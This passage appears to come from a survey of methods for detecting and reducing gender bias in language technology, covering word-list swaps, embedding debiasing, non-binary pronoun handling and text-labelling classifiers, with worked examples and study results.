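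Language models also make mistakes that a word list could not. In *Matriarchy Classics*, Draelos (2026) tried to swap the gender of every character in whole novels. In July 2026 Draelos gave ChatGPT the opening of *The Great Gatsby* and asked it to change only the gendered words. ChatGPT changed the narrator's dog from male to female but left the Finnish woman who cooks breakfast unchanged. Other models renamed characters inconsistently or missed gendered clothing. Draelos blames stereotypes in the models, which is plausible but hard to establish from one sentence.

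Draelos used a list of more than 930 swaps, including every plural and possessive, and a language model for the pronouns only. For each "her", the model chooses between "him" and "his", and the program checks that the answer is one of the two. Draelos proofread all of *The Great Gatsby* after the swaps, and 42 of its 3,407 sentences (about 1.2%) needed a correction or a manual edit. In one of them, a man with shaving foam on his cheekbone had become a woman, so Draelos moved the foam to her ankle.

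The program's list swaps "beautiful" and "handsome", so it would change "a beautiful evening" to "a handsome evening". This contradicts Draelos's claim that the program cannot wrongly change a genderless word because it changes only listed words.

Rewrites of shorter texts have come out better. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 posts about personal conflicts in four versions each, one for each combination of male and female writer and other person. Crowd workers rated 100 of the rewrites 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.4 for coherence, and 97.2% were consistent throughout. The workers did not rate word-list swaps for comparison.

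In a check of 50 rewrites, the other person had the intended gender in all 50, but the writer did in only 46. The writer's gender was probably harder to change because people telling their own story mostly call themselves "I", which leaves few gendered words to swap. These errors are too rare to explain the study's main result, that the other person's gender affected the models' verdicts much more than the writer's did.

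Clear instructions can prevent some errors when a language model swaps the gender in a text. The prompt in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, tells the model to change "28F" to "28M", which most word lists would miss, and to keep all other medical content exactly as written. Keeping that content protects the diagnosis, but it would also turn a pregnant woman into a pregnant man. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which covers rewriting text for purposes other than changing gender, reports that models sometimes return the text unchanged or add something that contradicts the rest. A program can easily detect unchanged text, but a person has to read the text to find contradictions.

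### When a plain swap is good enough

A plain swap works well when the author of the text controls every word. Lu and colleagues tested coreference systems with 20 short templates such as "The [OCCUPATION] ran because he was late." Each template describes one unnamed person, includes no facts that depend on sex, and has a single gendered word, "he", whose only counterpart is "she". The program fills in an occupation and swaps the pronoun, so any difference in a model's scores must come from that one word. Using a language model to make the swap could only add unwanted differences.

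The same holds for a template with "her", as long as its author writes both versions by hand. A person can check 20 sentences by reading them, but can't read all the text that trains a language model.

Plain swaps can also be good enough for training when the goal is only to balance which words occur together. Errors from the swaps did little harm in Lu and colleagues' small language model. The risk is greater for a model that will write text for people, because it may learn to write "drove his home".

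## Covering people who are neither men nor women

Swapping "he" and "she" leaves "they" unchanged, so the method can balance men and women in a text but does nothing for people who are neither. Suppose the earlier collection of 90 sentences about female nurses and 10 about male ones also had one about a non-binary nurse, meaning a nurse who is not, or not only, a man or a woman. Adding the swapped copies would give two such sentences among 202, which is still 1%.

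The other tools assume two genders too, each in its own way.

| Tool | Where it assumes two genders | Effect on text about someone who goes by "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words | The list has two columns | The text scores zero |
| Gender direction | One word's vector minus another's | "They" can only lean male, lean female or sit near 0, like "table" |
| Majority rule | More masculine or more feminine words | The text gets the label "neutral", like an article about a volcano |
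| Swapping | Each word has one partner | "They" stays "they" |
| Deleting | The list covers forms of "he" and "she" | "They" stays in the text |

The problem in the last row could do real harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and eleven words from biographies. Those eleven words include every form of "he" and "she" but not "they" or "their". If an employer used that list to clean letters of reference, a letter that calls the applicant "they" would keep its pronouns while the others lost theirs. The scrubbing would single out some of the people whose gender it was supposed to hide.

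Most research on gender bias in language technology has considered only two genders. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers on the subject. Of the 126 they collected in 2020, 93.6% considered only men and women, as did 82% of the 50 newer papers. Across both groups, 46 papers used word lists and 35 used matched pairs of words. About a third of the newer papers acknowledged that gender is not binary but still used a binary method.

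Some lists also tie gender to bodies. According to Devinney and colleagues, two lists that several studies reuse contain "uterus", "testosterone" and "ovarian cancer". They object that such lists exclude transgender people. They also say other researchers are wrong to call "he gave birth" meaningless, since some trans men do give birth. That seems right, although a word swap that produces thousands of such sentences still gives a model a false idea of how common they are.

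### What non-binary people said about the harm

Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, asked non-binary people how language technology could cause harm. They recruited 19 respondents through social media and mailing lists, all of whom knew something about AI. Sixteen use "they", five "she", three "he" and one "xe". The counts overlap because six people use more than one set of pronouns.

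The respondents tried online demonstrations of systems that find names in a text, work out whom a pronoun refers to, and translate. The researchers then asked whether these systems could harm non-binary people, without suggesting any harms themselves. For each task, more than 84% of the respondents could think of a possible harm. Respondents mentioned misgendering, or referring to someone in words that don't match their gender, for all three tasks.

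Respondents gave many specific examples. A program that looks for names may not recognise a chosen name such as "A Boyd" as a person, and an employer's software may then reject the résumé. If a text says that Alice Smith plays soccer for a team and then that "they scored the most goals", a program may link "they" to the team. Software that counts how often a text cites a researcher may miss mentions that use "xe". An automatic grader may mark singular "they" as a grammatical mistake. The respondents considered translation the most harmful of the three tasks.

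The survey is better evidence of the kinds of harm than of how common they are. Only nineteen people took part, all but two of them were white, and most lived in the United States, Canada or Western Europe. The researchers also asked what could happen, so some answers are predictions. Dev and colleagues acknowledge the narrow sample and describe the survey as the first in a series.

### How older models represented "they", "xe" and "ze"

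The same paper examined a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia and the language model BERT. The table shows how often five pronouns occur in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, which words are closest to them in the embedding, and the results of a test with BERT. Neopronouns are newer singular pronouns, such as "xe" or "ze", that some non-binary people use.

| Pronoun | Occurrences | Nearest words | BERT's accuracy |
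|---|---|---|---|
| he | over 15 million | his, man, himself | 86.1% |
| she | 4.8 million | her, woman, herself | 78.5% |
| they | 4.9 million | their, them, but | 52.1% |
| xe | 4,500 | xa, gtx, xf | 0% |
| ze | 7,400 | ya, gan, zo | 0% |

The counts in the last two rows are, if anything, too high. "Xe" in Wikipedia is mostly the name of an organisation, and "ze" is mostly a Polish word, so adding them to a word list would mostly count words that aren't pronouns.

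For the BERT test, the researchers wrote sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment" and had the model fill in the first word of the next sentence, "[blank] was feeling sick". They used 919 first names that are unisex or only weakly associated with one gender. The first sentence always contained a form of the person's pronoun, such as "their" or "xir", but BERT still misgendered the person in nearly half of the cases with "they" and all of the cases with "xe" and "ze". The test may slightly understate BERT's accuracy with "they", because the template has "was" after the blank and "they was" is not standard English. BERT failed every case with "xe" and "ze" because its vocabulary didn't contain them as words.

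Another experiment tested whether BERT could tell singular "they" from plural "they". The researchers hid the pronouns in a set of passages and trained two classifiers, one to separate passages with singular "they" from passages with plural "they" and one to separate passages with "he" from passages with plural "they". The classifier trained with "he" recognised 83.3% of new passages with plural "they", but the one trained with singular "they" recognised only 67.7%.

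The usual tests for occupational stereotypes found almost nothing about non-binary people. In GloVe, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.746 to "woman", 0.616 to "man" and 0.129 to "nonbinary", and "doctor" has 0.791, 0.809 and 0.037. The low scores for "nonbinary" reflect how little information the embedding has about non-binary people in these jobs, so they aren't evidence that it is unbiased. The words closest to "transman" did include insults such as "dishonest" and "careless", whereas "man" was close to "good" and "great". Rare words have unreliable neighbours, so the exact words mean little, but a separate test with several words for each group also found the binary words closer to pleasant terms.

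### Adding a third column

The obvious fix is to add a third column to the word list, which is easy when the program only counts words. The lexicon of You and colleagues already has a neutral column. Embeddings take more work, because the two-gender method subtracts one word's vector from another's, and that doesn't extend directly to three words.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had already written their formulas for sets of any size, so that others could apply them to race or religion. In place of pairs, the program receives sets of words, and μ is the average vector of a set. It computes

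C = the sum, over all sets and all words w in them, of (w − μ)ᵀ(w − μ) / (number of words in the set)

C is a square table of numbers that records how the words spread out around the average of their set. The program then picks the k directions in which the spread is largest. When the sets are pairs and k = 1, the result is the familiar gender direction.

Take one set, with he = (0.6, 0, 0.8), she = (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and they = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The average is (0, 0.2, 0.8). The spread along the first number is

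(0.6² + (−0.6)² + 0²) / 3 = 0.24

and along the second it is

((−0.2)² + (−0.2)² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.08

The third number is the same for "she", "he" and "they", so its spread is 0. The strongest direction runs from "she" to "he", and "they" is at 0 on it. The second direction separates "they" from the other two.

Let nurse = (−0.48, −0.36, 0.8), which leans female and away from "they". Neutralising removes the chosen directions from "nurse" and rescales the rest to length 1.

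| Similarity of "nurse" to | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| After removing one direction | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| After removing two directions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With one direction, "nurse" becomes equally similar to "he" and "she" but remains much less similar to "they". This result would pass a test that covers only men and women. With two directions, "nurse" becomes equally similar to all three pronouns.

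Equalising, the step that moves the gendered words themselves, fails outright with one direction. The formula puts each word at the shared average plus or minus a fixed distance along the gender direction. That leaves two places for three words, so "they" would end up with exactly the same vector as "he" or as "she", depending on which side of the average it happened to start. (In the example it starts exactly in the middle, and the formula divides by zero.)

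The mathematics can handle a third gender if k is at least 2, but finding words for the sets is harder. "They" differs from "he" and "she" mainly because it is usually plural. The second direction would therefore probably have more to do with grammatical number than with gender, and removing it from every neutral word would make "nurse" and "nurses" more alike. Adding "xe" would bring in a direction that points towards acronyms. Sets such as "father", "mother" and "parent" avoid both problems, but "parent" also covers men and women.

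Many gendered words also have no gender-neutral form. The lexicon of You and colleagues includes "aunt", "uncle", "niece" and "nephew" but no neutral counterpart for any of them. When they had a model rewrite sentences in neutral language, they told it to replace "aunt" and "uncle" with "relative", which could also mean a cousin. The lexicon's neutral column includes "themselves" but not newer English forms such as the title "Mx." and the reflexive "themself".

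Swapping among three columns is harder than swapping between two. Changing "she was late" to "they were late" means changing the verb as well, and a program making the reverse change has to determine whether "they" refers to one person or several.

### Neutral, unknown and non-binary

A third column in a gendered word list can easily mix up three kinds of text. "My sibling called" is neutral because the speaker has chosen a word without gender for someone who may well be a brother. In "Hello!", the speaker's gender is unknown. "Sam is agender and goes by xe" describes someone who is neither a man nor a woman. A list that counts all three as "neutral" will give a high total that shows nothing about people like Sam.

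The neutral column of You and colleagues shows how much "gender-neutral" and "non-binary" can differ in meaning. It contains "they" and "them", but also "people", "staff", "manager", "student" and "citizen". "The manager thanked the staff" therefore has two neutral terms, even if everybody at the firm is a man. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to check whether a model has avoided gendered words. But in one prompt they ask a model to make a sentence "gender-neutral and non-binary", as if the two were the same, and to replace "daring boy" with "adventurous child".

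Neutral was also the category they controlled least well. When they left only the neutral neurons of Llama 3.1 active and asked for neutral rewrites, the share of neutral words fell by 0.31 percentage points instead of rising. With Qwen 2.5, it rose by 0.22 points on the same sentences. They say that their method may pick up neurons that are not specific to one gender, especially for neutral text. The neutral category mixes pronouns with job titles and words for groups, so it may be too varied to have neurons of its own.

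The neutral label that Dinan and colleagues use for non-binary characters has the same problem, because the neutral pages in their Wikipedia data are mostly about places and things. The adjectives most typical of those pages include "tropical", "volcanic", "glacial" and "sandy". High accuracy on that label is therefore not evidence that a classifier works on biographies of non-binary people.

"Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification" has a separate label for unknown gender, but its classifiers were not trained to predict it. When the gender of a speaker or of the person addressed was unknown, the program assigned "masculine" or "feminine" at random and switched between them during training. The classifiers sensibly learned that a stranger is as likely to be a man as a woman, but they also learned that a stranger is always one or the other. For the new test set, crowd workers rewrote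 remarks so that they were clearly about, to or by a man or a woman, so the set has no examples of anyone else.

A third group can still be useful in a test, as long as nobody mistakes it for something else. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) tested whether programs that detect abusive tweets treat neutral wording differently. Few tweets contain such wording, so they had a program rewrite 60% of the tweets that it could make neutral, changing "she is an actress" to "they are an actor". They then ran the detectors on 3,006 invented sentences, a third of them male, a third female and a third neutral. The bias for neutral sentences was closer to the bias for male sentences than for female ones.

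This is evidence about the word "they", but the test covers the "non-binary gender identities" in the paper's title only in so far as "they" stands for them. Neutral wording was also rare in the training data, at 2% to 4% of the tweets in each class. A word that is neutral in one list can also be masculine in another. The rewriting program replaces "waitress" with "waiter" and "actress" with "actor", but You and colleagues count both replacements as masculine.

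Pronouns indicate gender better than job titles do, but they don't match it exactly. Eight of the 25 pronoun choices in the 2021 survey were "she" or "he", all by non-binary people, so a list would count some of the text about them as being about women or men. Not everyone who goes by "they" is non-binary. Dev and colleagues warn against treating everyone outside the binary as a single third group. A person with no gender and a person whose gender changes over time have little in common beyond not fitting the labels "woman" and "man".

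### What newer models get wrong

BERT's failure with "xe" is an old result. The 2023 benchmark MISGENDERED tested whether models that were given a person's pronouns could fill a gap in a sentence with the right form. Their average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with five newer models.

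| Model | he | she | they | Eight neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 95.3% to 98.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 64.9% to 85.4% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 49.1% to 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 1.2% to 70.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 did so badly with "he" and "she" that it probably misunderstood the task. Given a few solved examples, it scored at least 72.6% for every pronoun. The two best models had nearly solved the task by mid-2025, and all five models are now old. The task is fairly easy, though, because the prompt lists every form, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and the model only has to choose the one that fits the grammar.

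Models do worse when they have to keep using the same pronoun in free text. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, had 22 models continue passages that each used one of 11 sets of pronouns. The models used "he" and "she" most consistently and "they" less consistently, and often replaced neopronouns with "he" or "she".

The scores that they calculate from such results show how hard it is to say what fairness means with more than two genders. The one for pronoun recognition is

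score = 1 / (1 + standard deviation of the accuracies / average accuracy)

A model that got every set of pronouns right only 10% of the time would have a standard deviation of 0 and a perfect score of 1. For stereotypes, they had models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" and compared the pronouns with an equal split. They left out "they" because models use it so often, which leaves ten sets. A model that wrote "he" half the time and "she" half the time would score

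1 − (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) = 0.6

To score 1, it would have to use "thon", a pronoun that hardly anybody goes by, as often as "she". An equal split is at least a plausible ideal for two genders, but an odd one for eleven sets of pronouns. If the split instead matched how many people use each set, the rarer ones would almost never appear.

For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had 100 native English speakers write 640 short texts about a person, using "he", "she", singular "they" or no pronoun. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote each text in a journalistic style and in a humorous one. When the original said "he" or "she", the models got the person's gender wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. When it said "they" or had no pronoun, the models often added a gender that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For nouns with no stereotype, they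 chose "he" more often than "she".

In one text, a colleague writes of a Mrs. Thompson that "they've been on top of everything". GPT-4o changed this to "she has meticulously managed all details" but kept "they" inside a quotation. Gemini changed a neighbour called Mr. Jackson, who "seem fine", to a family, "the Jacksons". GPT-4o also changed "salesperson" to "salesman".

The models made the most errors with titles and with family words such as "husband", where the noun itself suggests a gender. Changing the pronoun is easier to defend in these cases, since most readers would guess "she" from "Mrs." But a writer who puts "they" after "Mrs. Thompson" still chose that pronoun, and the model changed it. A test that only swaps "he" and "she" would miss these errors because it contains only texts that the models handled well.

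A two-column list is quite good at catching rewrites that add a gender, because "he" or "she" appears in the rewrite but not in the original. The list can't show whom the pronoun refers to, so Kotek and colleagues used a language model to grade the rewrites and checked its answers by hand. They left out neopronouns because none of their writers used any and because the models already struggled with "they".

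### Is the binary itself the problem?

In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) thinks the problem is more fundamental than the number of gender categories. Calado draws on queer studies, where scholars have long held that pairs such as "heterosexual" and "homosexual" only look balanced, because one side serves as the norm and whatever fits neither side is overlooked. Calado finds the same thinking in two assumptions behind the measurement of bias.

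One assumption is that bias is either present or absent, or at least that one number can express it. The Word Embedding Association Test gives a single score whether the association is a stereotype, an insult or a result of the group rarely appearing in the text, although these need different remedies. Linking "delicate" with women may be harmless in itself, and Calado argues that the harm begins when people infer from it that women need protection.

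The other assumption is that the two genders are symmetrical, so that making them equal removes the bias. Hard debiasing places "gal" and "guy" at equal distances from every neutral word, and swapping treats each word as equivalent to its partner. But "spinster" is an insult, unlike "bachelor". The error that Tokpo and Calders found, in which a bachelor's degree became a "Spinster", is an example of the same problem.

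The point about symmetry seems stronger to me than the objection to single scores, and it also applies to the third column. A program that makes "he", "she" and "they" equally similar to "nurse" treats them as three versions of one thing, although "they" is also a plural and, for some people, a deliberate statement about who they are. The objection to single scores is weaker because researchers can run separate tests for insults, stereotypes and rarity, and they need a comparison to discover that "spinster" is worse than "bachelor".

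Calado doesn't recommend abandoning binary gender categories, and says the paper does not explicitly consider non-binary identities. It suggests adding more unusual combinations, such as "the pretty doctor", to the training text instead of trying to subtract bias from it. That might weaken the link between doctors and men, but it wouldn't teach a model what the pronoun "xe" means.

Researchers often keep to two genders because their data have only two. US labour statistics give the percentage of women in each occupation, and everyone else counts as a man. A researcher can use these figures to check whether a model exaggerates the share of women among nurses, but they include no non-binary share to compare with. Devinney and colleagues quote similar explanations from several papers, including one whose texts had too few examples of "ze".

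They accept some of these reasons but not others. One paper used only two genders to match existing datasets and said that this was not a rejection of non-binary people. Devinney and colleagues reply that it is one in practice, because each new dataset that copies the old ones gives the next researcher the same excuse. In their own earlier work, their category for gendered words that refer to neither men nor women turned out to contain mostly mixed groups, so they found other texts with enough about non-binary people. Researchers can't fill in a missing column for non-binary people in the labour statistics this way, so a study that relies on those statistics can only describe its results as a comparison of women and men.

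## Labelling whole texts by counting words or by training a classifier

Labelling records whether a text is masculine, feminine or neutral without changing the text, as deleting or swapping words would. A researcher might label a million comments to find out how many are about women. The simplest method is the counting rule that Dinan and colleagues used for comparison in 2020. It labels a text with whichever gender has more of its listed words in the text, or neutral if the numbers are equal, including when both are 0.

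The table applies the rule to six invented sentences, using the word lists that Gadhia and colleagues published. Columns m and f give the numbers of masculine and feminine words in each sentence.

| Sentence | m | f | Label | What a reader may know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My sister lost her keys. | 0 | 2 | feminine | It is about a woman |
| Her husband said he would call his brother. | 4 | 1 | masculine | It comes from a woman's biography |
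| The mayor thanked her husband and her son. | 2 | 2 | neutral | It is about a woman |
| Yes, sir, she is on her way. | 1 | 2 | feminine | It is about a woman, and the listener is a man |
| I fixed the boiler and went to bed. | 0 | 0 | neutral | A woman wrote it |
| The volcano last erupted in 1912. | 0 | 0 | neutral | It is about nobody |

Every listed word in "Her husband said he would call his brother" has the right label, but the sentence as a whole is labelled masculine, which is wrong for the woman's biography it comes from. The label is defensible for the sentence by itself, which is mostly about the husband. In the sentence about the mayor, the words "husband" and "son" cancel out her two pronouns. The sentence about the boiler gets the same label as the one about the volcano, although the writer of the boiler sentence was describing herself.

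Counting words labels longer texts more accurately if most of their gendered words refer to the main person. If 70% of the listed words in a woman's biography refer to women and 30% to men, a label based on one word is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three words is wrong 21.6% of the time, and a majority of nine is wrong 9.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that the words are independent. In real texts, extra words reduce the error less, because a paragraph about her father may contain ten masculine words in a row.

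### A classifier with three questions

Dinan and colleagues wanted a program that reads the whole sentence and separately labels the gender of the person it is about, the person it is addressed to and the person speaking. They label these separately because each can affect the wording. A man may use different adjectives for women and men, and he may also discuss hairstyling differently with a woman than with another man.

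The classifier uses the same design as BERT. It turns the text and each possible label, such as "TO:masculine", into vectors. A label's score is the dot product of its vector and the text's vector, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. For "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", it should rank "TO:masculine" above the other two TO labels and "AS:feminine" above the other two AS labels, whereas the counting rule gives the whole text only one label.

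A classifier needs many labelled examples, and the researchers took theirs from eight existing collections.

| Collection | Contents | Question | Where the gender labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Biographies | about | Counts of "he", "she" and "they" on each page |
| Funpedia | Wikipedia sentences in a chattier style | about | Much the same method as for Wikipedia |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Conversations about Wikipedia topics | about | Annotation of the conversations about biographies |
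| Image Chat | Conversations about pictures | about | A program that describes pictures |
| Yelp | Restaurant reviews | as | A program that guesses the reviewer's gender |
| ConvAI2 | Small talk between people playing characters | to, as | People who read the character descriptions |
| OpenSubtitles | Film dialogue | to, as | Family words and baby-name statistics, applied to characters' names |
| LIGHT | Small talk in a fantasy game | to, as | People who labelled the characters |

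Wikipedia supplied about 12 million examples and Yelp about 2 million. None of the others has more than about 350,000.

### Labels that came from a word list

The Wikipedia labels weaken the case against word lists because they come from counting pronouns on a list of three words. Each paragraph has the label its page got from that count. The OpenSubtitles labels also came from family words and name lists, so at least three of the eight collections depend on lists.

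The classifier's accuracy of about 87% on men's and women's Wikipedia paragraphs therefore measures its agreement with a pronoun count and doesn't show how often a reader would agree with its labels. If the count mislabels a page, the classifier learns the mistake, and the test scores it as correct for repeating it.

The classifier can still learn something that is not on the list. Across a whole page, "he" and "she" usually refer to the page's subject, though not in every paragraph. A paragraph about a woman's husband is labelled feminine because her page is, although a count within that paragraph alone would label it masculine. The classifier has to use other clues in such a paragraph, and it did much better than guessing even after the researchers deleted the listed words and names.

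A short word list seems to work badly for labelling short texts directly, but well enough for labelling long texts to train a classifier. The neutral label is the least reliable because it depends on "they", which is usually plural.

### How well the classifier did

For more reliable test labels, Dinan and colleagues used MDGENDER, their set of 2,345 remarks that crowd workers had rewritten to make the gender clear. One worker changed "How are you doing today Jahsim?" to "How are you doing today Mr. Jahsim?" The workers also said how sure they were that others would guess the gender.

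The table shows the average of the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women. A program that always gave the same gender would score 50%.

| Training examples | About | To | As |
|---|---|---|---|
| About only | 70.43% | 44.44% | 67.75% |
| To only | 50.12% | 49.39% | 50.41% |
| As only | 46.97% | 57.27% | 78.21% |
| All three | 62.59% | 78.25% | 72.15% |

The classifier trained only on "to" labelled almost everything masculine. The one trained on all three questions did best overall, though the specialised programs scored higher on "about" and "as". The paper gives this classifier's overall average as 67.13%, but the three figures in the last row average 71.0%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

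These scores probably overstate how well the classifier would do on ordinary conversation, because the workers deliberately added clues. On ConvAI2, OpenSubtitles and LIGHT, it identified the speaker's gender 55% to 59% of the time and the listener's 54% to 60% of the time, although the labels in those collections are noisy too. MDGENDER also contains errors. In one printed example, the speaker is labelled as certainly a woman but is a bee farmer called Alexsandro, who ends with "How about you ma'am?"

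The researchers did not test the counting rule on MDGENDER. Many of the rewritten remarks contain words such as "son", "her" and "Mr.", so a count might do fairly well on the "about" remarks, but it could not show whether "ma'am" describes the speaker or the listener. Without that test, the evidence that the classifier labels texts better than a word list is indirect.

The classifier trained on all three questions labelled 55.2% of neutral Wikipedia paragraphs correctly and gave a gender to the other 44.8%. MDGENDER has no neutral remarks, so testing on it could not have revealed this.

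Errors on the largest group can also distort the totals for a small one. Wikipedia has about 10 million masculine paragraphs and 1 million feminine ones. The classifier mislabelled 12.6% of masculine paragraphs, which would be 1.26 million across Wikipedia. If it labelled half of these feminine, it would add 630,000 false feminine labels to about 870,000 correct ones, and a researcher would count 1.5 million paragraphs about women instead of 1 million.

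### Controlling what a chatbot writes

Dinan and colleagues compared the list and the classifier as tools for controlling generated text. They used the classifier to label 250,000 remarks from Reddit and put each label in front of its remark. They then trained a text generator on the result, so that choosing the label "AS:feminine" would produce text like the remarks with that label. Another version used labels from the counting rule. Each version replied to 1,000 remarks, and the researchers counted the listed words in the replies.

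| Source of the labels | Listed words, feminine marker | Share feminine | Listed words, masculine marker | Share masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 1,158 | 81.8% | 1,459 | 94.8% |
| Classifier, about | 1,151 | 80.3% | 800 | 91.6% |
| Classifier, to | 246 | 52.0% | 372 | 75.0% |
| Classifier, as | 227 | 49.0% | 402 | 71.6% |

The word list gave the tightest control, as the researchers expected, because the test counts the same kind of word as the counting rule. The classifier's "about" labels gave nearly as much control. Its "to" and "as" labels produced far fewer listed words, and with the feminine marker those words were split about evenly between masculine and feminine.

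The researchers conclude that lists do not capture all aspects of gender. That is plausible, but these numbers cover only listed words, so they can't show that the "as" version sounded like a woman. The evidence for that is a handful of sample replies, such as "Awwww, that sounds wonderful" with the feminine marker and "You can do it bro!" with the masculine one. Both are stereotypes, and no readers were asked to judge them. One reply with the marker "ABOUT:feminine" was "She's a girl. She can't be a superhero!!!", so controlling gender with a classifier does not remove bias.

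Labelling the gender of the speaker and of the person discussed separately can reveal patterns that a single count would hide. The researchers applied the classifier to remarks that people had marked as offensive or inoffensive. Among remarks with a gender label for the speaker, 65.1% of the offensive ones were masculine, compared with 42.3% of the inoffensive ones. Among those with a label for the person discussed, 70.7% of the offensive ones were masculine, compared with 81.0% of the inoffensive ones. Offensive remarks therefore seem more likely than others to come from men and to be about women. But the classifier is poor at identifying a speaker's gender, and it may have learned to treat swearing as a sign of a male speaker.

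The classifier can also rank passages by how gendered they are. In the biography of the actress Linda Darnell, the paragraph it ranks most feminine mentions that she put her career on hold because of her husband. The sentence about this has "her" twice and "husband" once, so the counting rule would also label it feminine, but only by one word, which would not make it stand out.

### The OLMo 3 study

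Gadhia and colleagues had versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers. The prompt stated the worker's gender for 9,600 of the stories, so these can be used to test any labelling method. Counting pronouns could have labelled at most 84.1% of them correctly, because the other 15.9% had no gendered pronoun.

The researchers instead gave each story to flan-t5-xl, a language model, and asked whether the worker was male, female or of unstated gender. The prompt told the model to use any clue, including names and descriptions. They took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. It matched the gender OLMo 3 had been told to use for 90.5% of the stories, was the opposite gender for 5.5% and was "none" for 4.0%. Some of these mismatches may not be labelling errors, since OLMo 3 could have ignored the instruction or left no clue to the worker's gender.

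When the prompt left gender open, OLMo 3 became more likely to write about a female character with each of the three stages of training that follow its basic training. The odds rose to 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the basic model. If the basic model had written about women half the time, the model from the last stage would do so 76% of the time.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain this increase. If the labeller mislabelled men and women at the same rate, the measured share would rise from 50% to only 73%, so the errors would make the increase look smaller. However, the paper gives only a combined error rate for both genders, and a labeller that mislabelled men more often than women would inflate the measured share of women.

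A word count and a classifier can disagree and both be right. In the training data, for example, female words outnumber male ones, but most of the 15 occupations are linked to men. Suppose that 70 texts mention somebody's mother and call her "she", and 30 mention an engineer and call him "he". A count finds far more female words, although every worker in the texts is a man. This happens because the count includes everybody, such as the mothers and queens in stories, while the occupation labels cover only the workers.

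Gadhia and colleagues labelled occupations by giving another model up to 480 tokens (words or parts of words) around each mention of one. The model judged whether the text best fitted the statement that the worker was male, female or neither. It read only the user's side of each exchange, whereas the word count, according to the paper, covered the whole collection. The researchers don't report a human check of these labels, and a model that associates engineers with men might label an engineer "male" when the text gives no clue. Neither the count nor the labels explain why later training made the model under study write about more women.

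### Language models as annotators

*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of labelling by counting words and labelling with a language model. LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in blanks in several steps instead of going from left to right, wrote stories of about 80 words about people in 60 occupations. One labelling method counted gendered pronouns. The other used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model far weaker than the best models of late 2026, to identify the main character's gender.

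Among stories that both methods labelled male or female, the labels agreed 99.3% of the time on average. In about 7% of stories, the methods gave different genders or only one gave a gender. Two of the researchers labelled 300 stories by hand without seeing the automatic labels.

| Method | 200 stories from all eight test conditions | 100 stories on which the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 98.5% correct | 72% correct |
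| Counting pronouns | 91.0% correct | 23% correct |

Most of the counting errors came from stories that also contained pronouns for other characters, as in "Her husband said he would call his brother". The language model made 28 errors on the disputed stories. In 22 of them it answered "unclear", which leaves the character out of the totals rather than counting them as the wrong gender, and in only one did it choose the opposite gender. Its three errors on the other 200 stories all concerned non-binary characters, whom it also labelled "unclear".

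Even at 91% accuracy, the remaining errors affected one of the study's conclusions. Che and colleagues tested whether LLaDA's usual way of choosing words exaggerates occupational stereotypes. With the language model's labels, their measure of the exaggeration was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.51. With pronoun counts it was 0.15, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.38, so a researcher who had only counted pronouns could not have ruled out zero exaggeration. For Dream, the two labelling methods gave similar results (0.64 and 0.61).

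The same study suggests a better rule for people who have only a word list, which is to label each text by its first listed word. The first gendered word showed the main character's gender in 97% to 99.7% of stories. This rule would also correctly label "Her husband said he would call his brother" and the sentence about the mayor, but would mislabel "Yes, sir, she is on her way". It probably works best for short stories that introduce the main character at once.

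*Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of whether models use people's stated pronouns, reports that automatic checks sometimes differed from human judgements because the checks looked only at the beginning of a text and missed a wrong pronoun that came later.

Names are another substitute for pronouns. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) studies stories that ten language models wrote about people in 106 occupations. The researchers rejected pronoun counts because the stories had several characters and some were in the first person. Instead, they asked for the main character's full name in the prompt and used a program to guess the gender from it. They discarded a name only if the program's score was between 0.49 and 0.51, so a name nearly as common among women as among men could still count as evidence. They also labelled 3,000 stories by hand.

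A program can be accurate on the people it labels and still skip others. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compared language models with older tools that guess the gender of political scientists from their names. Every tool was right about more than 97% of the people it labelled. Claude Haiku labelled 45 of the authors for whom the tool Genderize.io gave no answer, and Gemini labelled 38. If the skipped names come mostly from certain countries or are mostly women's names, the totals for men and women can be wrong even though nearly all the labels are right. The human labels in this study were also guesses, which one person made from public profiles.

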